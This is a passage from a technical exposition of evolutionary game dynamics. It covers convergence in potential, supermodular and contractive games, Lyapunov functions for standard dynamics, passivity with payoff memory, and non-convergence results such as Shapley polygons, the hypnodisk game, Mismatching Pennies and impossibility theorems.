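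Average payoff rises with potential if the two are proportional. This happens when every payoff is homogeneous of the same degree k > −1, meaning that multiplying the number of users of every strategy by t multiplies all payoffs by tᵏ. The potential is then the average payoff divided by k + 1. In the coordination game k = 1, so the potential is half the average payoff. If route 1 took 2x₁ hours, k would also be 1. A third of the drivers would use it in equilibrium, and every trip would take 40 minutes, the lowest possible average.

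A toll can achieve the same alignment. If drivers on route 2 pay a toll worth x₂ hours for the delay they cause others, their travel time and toll add up to 2x₂ hours, and drivers split evenly between the routes. More generally, Sandholm shows that charging people for their effect on others turns any game with smooth payoffs into a potential game whose potential is the original game's average payoff.

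Roughgarden and Tardos proved that without tolls, the average trip in an equilibrium of self-interested drivers takes at most 4/3 of the minimum average time if the delay on each road is a nonnegative constant plus a nonnegative multiple of its traffic. The two-route example reaches that bound. If route 2 instead took x₂⁴ hours, the ratio would be about 2.15.

Adding a road can lengthen every driver's trip, an effect known as Braess's paradox. In one of Sandholm's networks, drivers split evenly between two routes that each take 23.5 minutes. A new link creates a third route that uses the most easily congested stretch of each old route. As drivers adjust, potential rises from −13.5 to about −13.37, but the equilibrium trip lengthens to 23.93 minutes.

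Convergence is especially strong in road networks where delays never fall as traffic grows. The potential f is then concave, which also makes the game contractive. Every equilibrium is a global maximum of f, so drivers cannot get stuck at an inferior local maximum.

### Supermodular games

In a *supermodular game*, strategies are ordered from low to high, and higher strategies become more attractive when others choose higher strategies. Let Xᵢ be the share of the population using strategies above i. State y is higher than state x if every Xᵢ is at least as large at y as at x. The game is supermodular if moving to a higher state never reduces the payoff advantage of any strategy i + 1 over strategy i.

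Sandholm's example is a search for trading partners, in which effort yields more when others also search. Suppose low, medium and high effort have payoffs a, 2a − 1.5 and 4a − 6.5, where a is average effort. Moving from low to medium effort raises the payoff by a − 1.5, and from medium to high by 2a − 5. Both gains increase with a, so the game is supermodular. It is not a potential game, because it fails even the weaker symmetry condition.

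Low effort is the best reply when a < 1.5, medium effort when a is between 1.5 and 2.5, and high effort when a > 2.5. So for each of the three levels, everyone choosing that level is an equilibrium. In any supermodular game, one can find the lowest equilibrium by starting with everyone at the lowest strategy and repeatedly moving everyone to the lowest best reply. The best replies can only go up, so the process stops within n steps. A similar process from the top finds the highest equilibrium, and all other equilibria lie between the two.

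Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, turned this order into a convergence result. In stochastic fictitious play, players respond to the frequencies of their opponents' past choices, with random disturbances to their payoffs. The expected motion follows a perturbed best response dynamic, such as logit. In terms of the Xᵢ, this dynamic is

dXᵢ/dt = (probability that a revising agent chooses a strategy above i) − Xᵢ.

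In the search game, let η = 0.25. When average effort is 2, a revising agent chooses more than low effort with probability 0.88 and high effort with probability 0.02. When average effort is 2.2, these probabilities rise to 0.95 and 0.08. An increase in either Xᵢ raises average effort, so it also raises the other's growth rate. Equations with this property are called *cooperative*.

If one path of a strongly cooperative equation starts higher than another, it stays higher, so no state on a cycle can be higher than another state on the same cycle. Morris Hirsch proved that almost all paths of such equations converge to rest points. Hofbauer and Sandholm conclude that, in smooth games with strict complementarity, stochastically perturbed best response dynamics converge from almost all starting states to perturbed equilibria, such as logit equilibria.

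Convergence along almost all paths cannot be strengthened to convergence along all paths. In another of Sandholm's examples, five or more populations are arranged in a ring, each with two strategies, and members of each population want to match the next one. Almost every path leads to a state where most people in every population make the same choice, but the boundary between the two basins of attraction contains paths that never settle. Benaïm and Faure (2010) proved in *Stochastic Approximation, Cooperative Dynamics and Supermodular Games* that the random process itself does not converge to certain repelling sets of the differential equation, and used this to extend the convergence result considerably.

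### Exact best responses and other protocols

The proof does not cover the exact best response dynamic because the theory of cooperative equations requires continuous derivatives, and exact best responses can jump as payoffs change. The proof also requires that when the payoff to one strategy rises, agents become less likely to choose each of the others. Random payoff disturbances guarantee this, but some other ways of smoothing best responses do not.

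The best response dynamic may still converge. In the search game, average effort moves straight toward 1, 2 or 3, depending on where it starts relative to the cutoffs. In 2007, Berger proved convergence more generally for two-population games in which each further step up brings a smaller gain. In these games, the strategy that revising agents choose changes by only one step at a time, and complementarity prevents these steps from forming a loop.

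The results for supermodular games are much narrower than those for potential games. Positive correlation rules out cycles in a potential game from every starting state, whether people imitate, compare payoffs or search for better strategies. The theorem for supermodular games covers only one family of protocols and excludes a small set of starting states. Positive correlation isn't enough for this theorem because it restricts only the overall angle between motion and payoffs, and the theorem requires choice probabilities that respect the order of the strategies.

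### Games close to potential games

Few games satisfy the symmetry condition exactly. Suppose that each payoff differs by at most δ from the corresponding payoff in a potential game with potential f. Under the best response dynamic, f still rises wherever the best strategy's payoff exceeds the average payoff by more than 2δ. Any cycle must therefore pass through states where this difference is at most 2δ.

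*Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) develops this idea for finitely many players who adjust in discrete time. Play converges to a set of approximate equilibria under better or best responses, and the frequencies of past choices approach a neighborhood of the equilibria under fictitious play. Both sets grow with the game's distance from a nearby potential game. Convex optimization can find a close potential game for any finite game, but these convergence results are weak if even the closest one is far away.

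That work left open whether the replicator dynamic still converges after a small change to a potential game. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) studies this question for a class of learning rules that includes the replicator dynamic, and for games at every distance from a potential game.

Whether play still converges after a change to a potential game can depend on the size of the change. A game in which each of three strategies earns 1 against itself and 0 against the others is a potential game. If we add δ times standard Rock-Paper-Scissors (w = l = 1) with δ < 1, all three corners remain strict equilibria, and the replicator dynamic converges to one of them from almost every starting state. If δ > 1, the corners are no longer equilibria. Subtracting 1 from every payoff then gives bad Rock-Paper-Scissors with w = δ − 1 and l = δ + 1, so almost every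 path approaches the heteroclinic cycle around the edges.

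## Convergence in contractive games

Potential games depend on an exact symmetry, which almost any change in payoffs destroys. Another property also leads to convergence and can survive such changes. A population game is *contractive* if

(y − x)·(F(y) − F(x)) ≤ 0

for every pair of states x and y. It is *strictly contractive* if the left-hand side is negative whenever x and y differ, and *conservative* if it is always zero.

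The name "contractive" describes how these games behave under the projection dynamic, which follows payoffs as directly as the simplex allows. If two populations play the same game from different starting states, the squared distance between their states x and y changes at the rate 2(y − x)·(F(y) − F(x)), so in a contractive game the states never move apart. *Stable Games and their Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2009) developed the general theory under an older name, stable games.

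### Self-defeating externalities

If payoffs are smooth, it is enough to check small changes. Let z be a small shift in the shares, so that its entries sum to zero, and let DF(x) be the matrix of partial derivatives of the payoffs. The game is contractive exactly when

z·DF(x)z ≤ 0

for every state x and every such z. Hofbauer and Sandholm call this condition *self-defeating externalities*. If a few people switch from strategy i to strategy j, the switch must not raise j's payoff relative to i's. In the two-route example, drivers who move to route 2 slow it down without changing the time on route 1, so the game is strictly contractive. Coordination games fail the condition because each new user makes a strategy more attractive.

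In Rock-Paper-Scissors, z·Az = (w − l)(z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ + z₃z₁). Because the entries of z sum to zero, the last bracket equals −‖z‖²/2, so

z·Az = −((w − l)/2)‖z‖².

The good game is therefore strictly contractive, the standard game is conservative, and the bad game is neither. With w = 2 and l = 1, the distance between two interior paths of the projection dynamic halves about every 1.4 units of time.

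Potential games with concave potentials are contractive. Wars of attrition are also contractive. In these games, the player willing to wait longer wins a prize, and both players' payoffs fall with the time until one gives up. Symmetric zero-sum games are conservative.

A game can be strictly contractive without having a potential. Suppose each of three strategies earns −1 against itself and 0 against the others. This game has a concave potential, and z·DF(x)z = −‖z‖². Adding δ times standard Rock-Paper-Scissors, for any nonzero δ, removes the potential but leaves z·DF(x)z unchanged. If δ > 1, adding 1 to every payoff then gives good Rock-Paper-Scissors with w = δ + 1 and l = δ − 1. Transportation researchers used the same idea around 1980 to study traffic in which drivers on different routes delay one another by unequal amounts.

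With several populations, strict contraction requires people to affect the payoffs of others in their own population. Suppose instead that there are two populations and each one's payoffs depend only on the other's state, as in Matching Pennies. Every term of z·DF(x)z then multiplies a shift in one population by a shift in the other, so reversing one population's shift reverses the sign of the expression. In a contractive game the expression can't be positive before or after the reversal, so it is always zero and the game is conservative.

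### The set of equilibria

Let x be a Nash equilibrium of a contractive game, so that (y − x)·F(x) ≤ 0 for every state y. Adding the definition of a contractive game gives

(y − x)·F(y) ≤ 0 for every y.

At every state y, the equilibrium mix therefore earns at least the population's average payoff. Hofbauer and Sandholm call a state with this property *globally neutrally stable*.

Conversely, every globally neutrally stable state x is a Nash equilibrium, even if the game is not contractive. Applying the inequality at the mix εy + (1 − ε)x and dividing by ε gives (y − x)·F(εy + (1 − ε)x) ≤ 0. Letting ε go to zero then gives the Nash condition.

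In a contractive game, the Nash equilibria are exactly the states x that satisfy (y − x)·F(y) ≤ 0 for every y. For each fixed y, this inequality is linear in x, so it restricts x to one side of a plane. The set of equilibria is the intersection of these regions and is therefore convex. For example, the equilibria of the game with payoff rows (−1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 0) form a line segment.

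If the game is strictly contractive, the inequality is strict for every y other than x, and x is *globally evolutionarily stable*. No other state y can be an equilibrium, because the mix x would earn more at y than y does. W. D. Hamilton used a version of global evolutionary stability in 1967, under the name "unbeatable strategy", to study sex ratios in animals.

A game with linear payoffs is strictly contractive if it has an ESS that uses every strategy. But a game's only equilibrium can be unstable, as in bad Rock-Paper-Scissors.

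### Why positive correlation is not enough

In a contractive game, the payoff vector at any state makes an acute or right angle with the direction toward an equilibrium. Positive correlation requires an acute angle between the population's direction of motion and the payoff vector. Both conditions can hold while the population moves away from equilibrium, because two acute angles can add up to more than 90 degrees.

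At (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors, the payoff vector (−0.1, 0.3, −0.2) is exactly perpendicular to the direction to the center, about (−0.167, 0.033, 0.133). A population that moves along the payoff vector with a slight outward tilt therefore satisfies positive correlation while moving away from the center, and if it tilts outward often enough, it never converges.

In a potential game, the potential rises under every dynamic with positive correlation. Contractive games have no single function that works for all these dynamics, so researchers must construct a Lyapunov function for each one.

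### A function for each dynamic

The table gives the functions that Sandholm lists for the five basic dynamics, with the logit function rewritten in a shorter form. F̂ᵢ is the excess payoff to strategy i, x* is an equilibrium, and Lᵢ is the probability that a revising agent chooses i under logit. The last column shows how fast each function changes at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors with w = l = 1, using η = 0.1 for logit.

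| Dynamic | Lyapunov function | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Σᵢ xᵢ* log(xᵢ*/xᵢ) | 0 |
| Best response | maxᵢ F̂ᵢ | −0.300 |
| Logit | η Σᵢ xᵢ log(xᵢ/Lᵢ) | −0.306 |
| BNN | ½ Σᵢ [F̂ᵢ]₊² | −0.027 |
| Smith | ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ[Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊² | −0.030 |

The BNN function, Γ, adds up the squares of the positive excess payoffs. It is zero exactly at the Nash equilibria. Its derivative with respect to F̂ᵢ is [F̂ᵢ]₊, which is also the BNN switch rate τᵢ, so

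dΓ/dt = Σᵢ τᵢ dF̂ᵢ/dt.

Let V be the motion of the population and λ the sum of the switch rates τᵢ. The payoffs change at the rates DF(x)V, and the average payoff changes at the rate x·DF(x)V + V·F. Substituting these gives

dΓ/dt = (τ − λx)·DF(x)V − λ V·F.

Under the BNN dynamic τ − λx is V itself, so

dΓ/dt = V·DF(x)V − λ V·F.

Contraction makes the first term zero or negative. Positive correlation makes the second term negative away from equilibrium, because V·F and λ are both positive there. Γ therefore falls from every starting state until the population reaches the set of Nash equilibria. At the state in the table, the first term is zero and the second is −0.3 × 0.09 = −0.027.

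In bad Rock-Paper-Scissors, the first term is ((l − w)/2)‖V‖², which is positive. Near the center it is larger than the second term, because it shrinks with the square of the distance from the center and the second term shrinks with the cube. Γ therefore rises, and the population moves away from the center.

The best response function G, which is the highest excess payoff, obeys a similar equation, dG/dt = V·DF(x)V − G. In a contractive game, G therefore falls at least as fast as e^(−t).

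Under the replicator dynamic, relative entropy changes at the rate (x − x*)·F(x), which is negative away from x* in a strictly contractive game but zero throughout standard Rock-Paper-Scissors. In strictly contractive games, every path converges to x* if every strategy used in x* is present at the start. In conservative games, the argument proves only Lyapunov stability. The same is true of the projection dynamic, whose Lyapunov function is the squared distance to equilibrium.

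### Integrable protocols

The BNN calculation works because the switch rates are the partial derivatives of a single function of the excess payoffs. Protocols with this property are *integrable*. If the rates are smooth, integrability means that a rise in strategy j's excess payoff affects the switch rate to strategy i as much as an equal rise in i's affects the switch rate to j. This holds whenever each rate depends only on its own strategy's excess payoff, as under BNN. Hofbauer and Sandholm adapted the integrability condition from work by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell on learning in repeated games.

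Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that under every integrable excess payoff protocol, the equilibria of a contractive game attract all paths. They establish asymptotic stability only if the equilibrium is unique or each strategy's rate depends only on that strategy's excess payoff. In *Payoff Dynamics Model and Evolutionary Dynamics Model*, Park, Martins and Shamma (2019) prove asymptotic stability without either condition.

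To show what can go wrong without integrability, Hofbauer and Sandholm alter the BNN protocol for standard Rock-Paper-Scissors. They multiply the switch rate to each strategy by a factor that depends on the excess payoff of the strategy it beats. The factor is 1 if that excess payoff is zero or less, and falls to ε² as the excess payoff rises to ε. For example, people rarely switch to Paper while Rock is doing well. The rate to Paper then depends on Rock's payoff, but the rate to Rock does not depend on Paper's, so the protocol is not integrable.

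The altered protocol still satisfies positive correlation and Nash stationarity. Suppose half the population plays Rock, 15 percent Paper and 35 percent Scissors, and let ε = 0.05. Rock's excess payoff is 0.2, Paper's is 0.15 and Scissors' is −0.35. Under BNN, the motion is about (0.025, 0.098, −0.123), which brings the population closer to the center. Under the altered protocol, it is about (0.100, −0.030, −0.070), because nearly everyone who switches chooses Rock. V·F is still positive (0.04), but the population moves away from the center. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that for ε below 1/10, many paths enter limit cycles.

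Integrability prevents this by restricting the average motion around the center. In standard Rock-Paper-Scissors, as a point travels along a circle around the center, the change in its payoff vector always points toward the center. Under integrability, the integral of the switch rates against these changes is zero over a full lap, so the inflow τ pushes neither inward nor outward on average. The outflow −λx always pushes inward, so the total motion is inward on average.

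### What pairwise comparison needs

Under pairwise comparison, the switch rate depends on the agent's current strategy, so the argument for excess payoff protocols does not apply directly. Hofbauer and Sandholm require *impartiality*, which means that the switch rate from strategy i to strategy j must have the form φⱼ(Fⱼ − Fᵢ), where the function φⱼ may depend on j but not on i. The Smith dynamic satisfies this condition.

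Without impartiality, a better strategy can lose users faster than a worse one. Suppose three strategies earn 0, 1 and 2. Under the Smith protocol, users of the worst strategy leave at rate 1 + 2 = 3, and users of the middle one leave at rate 1. If users of the worst strategy respond only a tenth as strongly, they leave at rate 0.3, more slowly than users of the middle strategy.

Let ψⱼ be the integral of φⱼ from zero. For a user of strategy i, the sum Σⱼ ψⱼ(Fⱼ − Fᵢ) measures how much they could still gain by switching. The Lyapunov function is the population average of this sum. It changes for two reasons. First, payoffs change as the population does, which contributes V·DF(x)V, and this is never positive in a contractive game. Second, people switch to better strategies, and each switch reduces what that person could still gain. Impartiality ensures this reduction, because the same functions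 ψⱼ apply to everyone. In the table, the Smith dynamic's rate of −0.030 comes entirely from the switches.

### Stability near a regular ESS

Few games with many strategies are contractive everywhere, but a game may be contractive near a particular equilibrium. A state x* is a *regular ESS* if unused strategies earn strictly less than those in use, and if z·DF(x*)z < 0 for every nonzero shift z among the strategies in use. *Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics* (Sandholm, 2010) proves that such a state is asymptotically stable under the best response dynamic, every impartial pairwise comparison dynamic, and every excess payoff dynamic in which the rate of switching to a strategy depends only on that strategy's excess payoff.

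If x* uses every strategy, the game is strictly contractive near x*, and the functions already constructed prove local stability. The proof is harder when x* is on the boundary, because contraction holds only for shifts among the strategies in use. For example, suppose Weibull's Hawk-Dove game gains a third strategy that earns 5 against itself and 0 against Hawks and Doves, who also earn 0 against it. The state with two thirds Hawks and one third Doves is a regular ESS, since Hawks and Doves both earn 2/3 and the third strategy earns 0. The game as a whole is not contractive, and the state in which everyone uses the third strategy is a strict equilibrium.

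Near the mixed equilibrium x*, people leaving the third strategy can make the BNN function Γ rise. Sandholm therefore adds a penalty Cm to Γ, where C is a constant and m is the share of the population using strategies absent from x*. These strategies earn less than average near x*, so nobody switches to them and m falls at the rate λm. Shifts between Hawks and Doves contribute at most zero to the first term of dΓ/dt, and the remaining shifts contribute at most Kλm for some constant K. If C is at least K, the penalty falls fast enough to offset any rise in Γ from those shifts. The proofs for the best response and pairwise comparison dynamics add the same penalty.

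In 1997, Ross Cressman used linear approximations to study imitation. He showed that at an interior equilibrium, growth rates under every smooth payoff monotonic dynamic respond to small shifts as they do under the replicator dynamic, up to a common factor. If that factor is positive, a regular ESS is asymptotically stable. A similar argument works on the boundary, where strategies not used in the equilibrium have negative growth rates.

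Daniel Friedman had argued in 1991 that an ESS should not count as a general condition for stability. The results of Cressman and Sandholm support using regular ESS as such a condition for a single population. Sandholm left open whether the results for direct evaluation extend to every ESS.

### Imitation beyond the replicator dynamic

In 2015 Sandholm called it an open question whether global convergence in contractive games extends to other imitative dynamics. The concave example from the section on Weibull's classes shows that it does not extend to all of them. Its dynamic is imitative and its game, good Rock-Paper-Scissors, is strictly contractive, but paths that start close enough to the edges approach the heteroclinic cycle instead of the center.

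Aggregate monotonic dynamics do converge in strictly contractive games, because they follow the same paths as the replicator dynamic. *On imitation dynamics in potential population games* (2017) proves global convergence for a broad class of imitation dynamics in potential games, which include contractive games with concave potentials. It remains an open question which other imitative dynamics converge in contractive games without a potential. One obstacle is that when Sandholm studied local stability, there was no known generalization of the relative entropy function to these other dynamics.

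### Payoffs with memory

So far, payoffs have depended only on the current state. But drivers may respond to a running average of recent travel times, or try to predict future ones. Park and colleagues study such cases with *passivity*, a method from control theory for analyzing systems connected in a loop. Here, the population's state x changes in response to the payoffs p, which a payoff mechanism generates from x.

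A dynamic is *δ-passive* if it has a nonnegative storage function S(x, p) that never rises faster than (dx/dt)·(dp/dt). The BNN storage function is Γ with p in place of F(x). The earlier calculation then gives

dS/dt = (dx/dt)·(dp/dt) − λ (dx/dt)·p.

In an ordinary contractive game, the first term is V·DF(x)V and cannot be positive. When the payoff mechanism has memory, the term may be positive at times, but its integral over time must have an upper bound that depends only on the mechanism's initial state and the population's maximum speed. Park and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the equilibria attract every path for integrable excess payoff and impartial pairwise comparison protocols. *Nash Equilibrium Learning In Large Populations With First-Order Payoff Modifications* (2025) uses a similar bound and notes that the sum of two payoff mechanisms that satisfy it also satisfies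 it.

Suppose people respond to smoothed payoffs q, which follow dq/dt = α(F(x) − q). Park and colleagues verify a suitable bound for certain games with concave potentials. Contraction alone does not guarantee convergence under smoothing. In standard Rock-Paper-Scissors with w = l = 1, the logit dynamic with η = 0.1 converges when people respond to current payoffs. With smoothing at rate α = 1, people react to outdated payoffs, and two of the eigenvalues at the center have real part about 0.70, so the center repels nearby paths.

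Park and colleagues find that the BNN dynamic converges faster in a simulated three-route congestion game when payoffs include an anticipatory term based on their recent trend.

The logit dynamic can also converge in games that fail to be contractive by a limited amount. The random element in people's choices makes S fall faster than δ-passivity requires, by at least η‖dx/dt‖², a margin that the BNN and Smith dynamics lack. In bad Rock-Paper-Scissors with w = 1 and l = 2, the first term is at most ½‖dx/dt‖², so the logit dynamic converges to the center from every starting state if η > ½.

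*Passivity, No-Regret, and Convergent Learning in Contractive Games* (2025) distinguishes δ-passivity, which concerns rates of change, from equilibrium-independent passivity, which concerns deviations from an equilibrium. Relative entropy is a storage function for the equilibrium-independent passivity of the replicator dynamic. Its rate of change is exactly (x − x*)·(p − p*), where p* is the payoff vector at an interior equilibrium, so the passivity inequality has no slack that would make closed orbits spiral inward.

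In *Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games*, Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026) create such a margin by adding memory to the dynamic. Under the ordinary replicator dynamic, each strategy has a score equal to its accumulated payoff, and its share is proportional to the exponential of that score. Abdelraouf and colleagues add a filtered version of past payoffs to the score. In their example, the filter adds two weighted totals of past payoffs, with weights that decay as e^(−t) and e^(−2t), so recent payoffs count for more.

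They prove that with any strictly passive filter, an isolated interior equilibrium of a contractive game attracts nearby paths. The center of standard Rock-Paper-Scissors is one such equilibrium. Their global convergence theorem requires a strictly contractive game with a symmetric payoff matrix. Such a game has a concave potential, which no version of Rock-Paper-Scissors has, so the theorem does not cover any of them.

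## Cycles and chaos in population games

Convergence in potential, supermodular and contractive games depends on special features of the payoffs. Without them, a population can cycle forever, and with four or more strategies it can move chaotically. Some games produce cycles under every dynamic in a broad class.

### Bad Rock-Paper-Scissors

When w = 1 and l = 2, paths that leave the center approach the heteroclinic cycle along the edges of the triangle under the replicator dynamic. They instead approach closed orbits inside the triangle under the best response, BNN and Smith dynamics, and under the logit dynamic with little noise.

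The best response orbit has an exact formula. In both games, the highest payoff is proportional to e^(−t), so it approaches zero. In the standard game, it is zero only at the center, so paths converge there. In the bad game, all three strategies earn −1/3 at the center, and the highest payoff is zero on a smaller triangle around it. Paths that start inside this triangle move out to it, and paths that start outside move in.

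One corner of the small triangle is (2/7, 4/7, 1/7), where Paper and Scissors earn 0 and Rock earns −1. From there, people who revise choose Scissors, and the shares of Rock and Paper shrink at the same rate. When both have halved, the state is (1/7, 2/7, 4/7), Rock earns as much as Scissors, and people who revise start choosing Rock. Each side takes log 2 ≈ 0.69 units of time, so a lap takes about 2.08. For general payoffs with l > w, the shares at each corner are proportional to w², wl and l², so the triangle shrinks to the center as l approaches w.

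Andrea Gaunersdorfer and Josef Hofbauer, who analyzed this game in 1995, called the orbit a *Shapley polygon* after Lloyd Shapley, who constructed the first example of such cycling in 1964. The players in his example used fictitious play, in which each player chooses a best response to the average of the opponent's past choices.

The BNN and Smith orbits have no such formula, but the *Poincaré-Bendixson theorem* proves that they exist. By this theorem, a bounded path in the plane that stays away from rest points must approach a closed orbit. In the bad game, the BNN function Γ from the previous section rises near the center, so a path that leaves a small region around the center cannot return to it. The path also cannot leave the triangle. Nash stationarity rules out rest points between that region and the edges, so the path must approach a closed orbit there. The same argument works for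 the Smith dynamic with its own function. The theorem does not locate the orbit or show that it is the only one.

### How much noise removes the cycle

Under the logit dynamic, the cycle disappears when the noise level η reaches 1/6. If Lᵢ is the probability that a revising agent chooses strategy i, the divergence of the logit vector field is

(l − w)(L₁L₂ + L₂L₃ + L₃L₁)/η − 2.

The second bracket is at most 1/3, so with w = 1 and l = 2 the divergence is at most 1/(3η) − 2. This bound is zero when η = 1/6 and negative when η is larger. At η = 1/6, the divergence is still negative everywhere except at the center. The flow therefore shrinks every area when η ≥ 1/6, so no closed orbit can exist. Since the center is the only rest point at every noise level, every path converges to it for these values of η.

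When η is below 1/6, the eigenvalues at the center have positive real part, 1/(6η) − 1, so nearby paths move away from the center and, by the Poincaré-Bendixson theorem, approach a cycle. At η = 0.1, the level Sandholm uses in his diagram, the real part is about 0.67. The passivity argument in the previous section guaranteed convergence only for η above 1/2.

A noise level of 1/6 barely affects choices when payoffs differ a lot. In an all-Rock population, 99.75 percent of revising agents would still choose Paper. But payoffs are nearly equal close to the center, so the same noise stops small swings from growing.

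Random mutation can also stabilize the center, so not every dynamic produces cycles in bad Rock-Paper-Scissors. Showing that a whole class of dynamics fails to converge requires a game whose incentives rule out convergence whatever the revision protocol.

### The hypnodisk game

In *Survival of Dominated Strategies under Evolutionary Dynamics*, Hofbauer and Sandholm (2010) construct such a game, with three strategies and nonlinear payoffs, in four steps. They use it to show that strictly dominated strategies can survive on cycles.

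1. Start with the coordination game in which each strategy's payoff equals its own share. Ignoring the average level of payoffs, the payoff vector at x is x − c, where c is the center of the triangle, so incentives point straight outward.
2. Draw two circles around c, both small enough to fit inside the triangle.
3. Leave payoffs inside the inner circle unchanged. Between the circles, rotate the payoff vector by an angle θ that grows steadily from 0 to 180 degrees.
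4. Outside the outer circle, keep the full rotation of 180 degrees, so that incentives point straight inward.

The resulting payoffs are

H(x) = c + cos θ (x − c) + (sin θ/√3)(x₂ − x₃, x₃ − x₁, x₁ − x₂).

Halfway between the circles, θ is 90 degrees and the incentives match those of standard Rock-Paper-Scissors with the cycle reversed. If the state (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) lies there, the three strategies earn about 0.39, 0.16 and 0.45.

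Under any dynamic that satisfies positive correlation, the motion makes an acute angle with the payoff vector, so the population moves away from c inside the inner circle and toward c outside the outer one. Every path except the one resting at c therefore enters the ring between the circles and stays there. Payoffs are unequal throughout the ring, so it contains no Nash equilibrium. If the dynamic also satisfies Nash stationarity, the ring contains no rest point either, so every path that enters it must approach a closed orbit.

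There is a game in which every Lipschitz continuous dynamic with positive correlation and Nash stationarity fails to converge. These dynamics include the BNN and Smith dynamics and the hybrids of imitation and direct search. The two conditions don't determine the speed of motion or its exact direction, so the shape of the cycle varies between dynamics.

Hofbauer and Jeroen Swinkels had already found a family of games with linear payoffs that has a similar effect. It has four strategies, with payoffs

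- F₁ = −x₃ + εx₄
- F₂ = −x₄ + εx₁
- F₃ = −x₁ + εx₂
- F₄ = −x₂ + εx₃

When ε = 0, this is a potential game whose potential, −(x₁x₃ + x₂x₄), is highest on the loop of four edges from strategy 1 to 2, 3, 4 and back to 1. Every state on the loop is an equilibrium, and most paths converge to the loop. When ε is positive, the even mix is the only equilibrium. In a population of strategy 1 users, strategy 2 earns ε and starts to spread, and each strategy in turn gives way to the next. For small ε, most paths still approach an attractor near the loop, far from equilibrium. How small ε must be can depend on the dynamic, which is one reason Hofbauer and Sandholm preferred the hypnodisk.

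### Mismatching Pennies

The hypnodisk argument relies on positive correlation. With several populations, convergence can fail even without positive correlation. The standard example is Mismatching Pennies, which J. S. Jordan introduced in 1993. Three players each show heads or tails. The first earns 1 for differing from the second, the second for differing from the third, and the third for differing from the first. Otherwise a player earns 0. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads with probability 1/2.

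If x, y and z are the shares showing heads in three separate populations, the replicator dynamic is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y), dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2z), dz/dt = z(1 − z)(1 − 2x).

The eigenvalues at the even split are −1/2 and about 0.25 ± 0.43i, so most nearby paths spiral away. Almost all paths approach a heteroclinic cycle connecting six corners of the cube of states.

Under the best response dynamic, almost all paths approach a six-sided Shapley polygon inside the cube. At each corner, one population is evenly split and another is about to change its target. At one corner, the shares playing heads in the three populations are about (0.50, 0.69, 0.19). Paths take about 0.48 units of time to travel each side, which is the natural logarithm of the golden ratio, 1.618.

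### Uncoupled dynamics

A dynamic is *uncoupled* if how each player's strategy changes can depend on the other players' current strategies but not on their payoff functions. Most economic models of learning have this property, because people rarely know what others want. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) prove in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no uncoupled dynamic of the kind they study is guaranteed to converge to equilibrium, even in games with only one equilibrium.

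As Sandholm states the result for Mismatching Pennies, the assumptions are that

- the dynamic is a smooth differential equation in the current population states, without memory or randomness;
- it is uncoupled;
- it satisfies Nash stationarity;
- the equilibrium is *hyperbolic*, meaning that none of its eigenvalues has zero real part.

Under these assumptions, the equilibrium is unstable and paths from almost all starting states do not converge. The assumptions do not require people to move toward strategies with higher payoffs.

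A linear approximation explains the instability. If the first player's payoffs stay fixed, small changes to the other two players' payoffs can move the equilibrium from (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) to (x′, 1/2, z′) for any x′ and z′ close to 1/2. The first population must be at rest at all these equilibria, and its equation is the same for all of them because it does not depend on the other players' payoffs. To first order, its motion near the original equilibrium must therefore have the form a(y − 1/2) for some number a.

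By the same argument, the second population moves at the rate b(z − 1/2) and the third at the rate c(x − 1/2). The eigenvalues λ then satisfy λ³ = abc. If abc is not zero, at least one of its three cube roots has a positive real part, so the equilibrium is unstable. If abc is zero, all eigenvalues are zero, which hyperbolicity rules out. The replicator dynamic is the case a = b = c = −1/2.

In a single population, everyone has the same payoff function, so uncoupledness imposes no restriction. The theorem is therefore about games with several populations and complements the hypnodisk result for a single population.

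Randomness and memory can restore convergence. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that if a game has a pure Nash equilibrium, uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods of play can reach such an equilibrium with probability one.

### An impossibility theorem without uncoupledness

This left open whether a dynamic could converge in every game if each player's motion could depend on everyone's payoffs. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, prove that none can, but they use a demanding definition of convergence. They assume only that the dynamic is continuous and deterministic and that every Nash equilibrium is a rest point. They call such a dynamic *Nash convergent* if some continuous function V of the state

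- falls along every path outside the set of equilibria, and
- has the same value throughout each connected piece of that set.

Their counterexample is a two-player game from Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Center | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

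The equilibria of this game form a six-sided loop in the four-dimensional space of mixed strategies. Suppose that a Nash convergent dynamic exists, and consider a disc whose edge is the loop. Because V falls everywhere off the loop, the dynamic would eventually carry the whole disc into a thin tube around the loop. The edge of the disc wouldn't move, because the points on the loop are rest points. The disc would then still span the loop while lying entirely inside the tube, which is impossible because the tube has a hole in the middle. Milionis and colleagues make this argument precise with the *Conley index*, a topological invariant of attractors, and prove a version for discrete time.

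Nash convergence requires more than every path ending at an equilibrium. The paper gives an example on the disc x² + y² ≤ 1, where points move upward at speed 1 − x² − y². Every interior path rises from the lower half of the boundary circle to the upper half, so every path ends at a rest point. But no suitable V exists, because V would have to decrease along these paths but have the same value everywhere on the circle. Small disturbances could also push a point along the circle from the top to the bottom, where it could start rising again.

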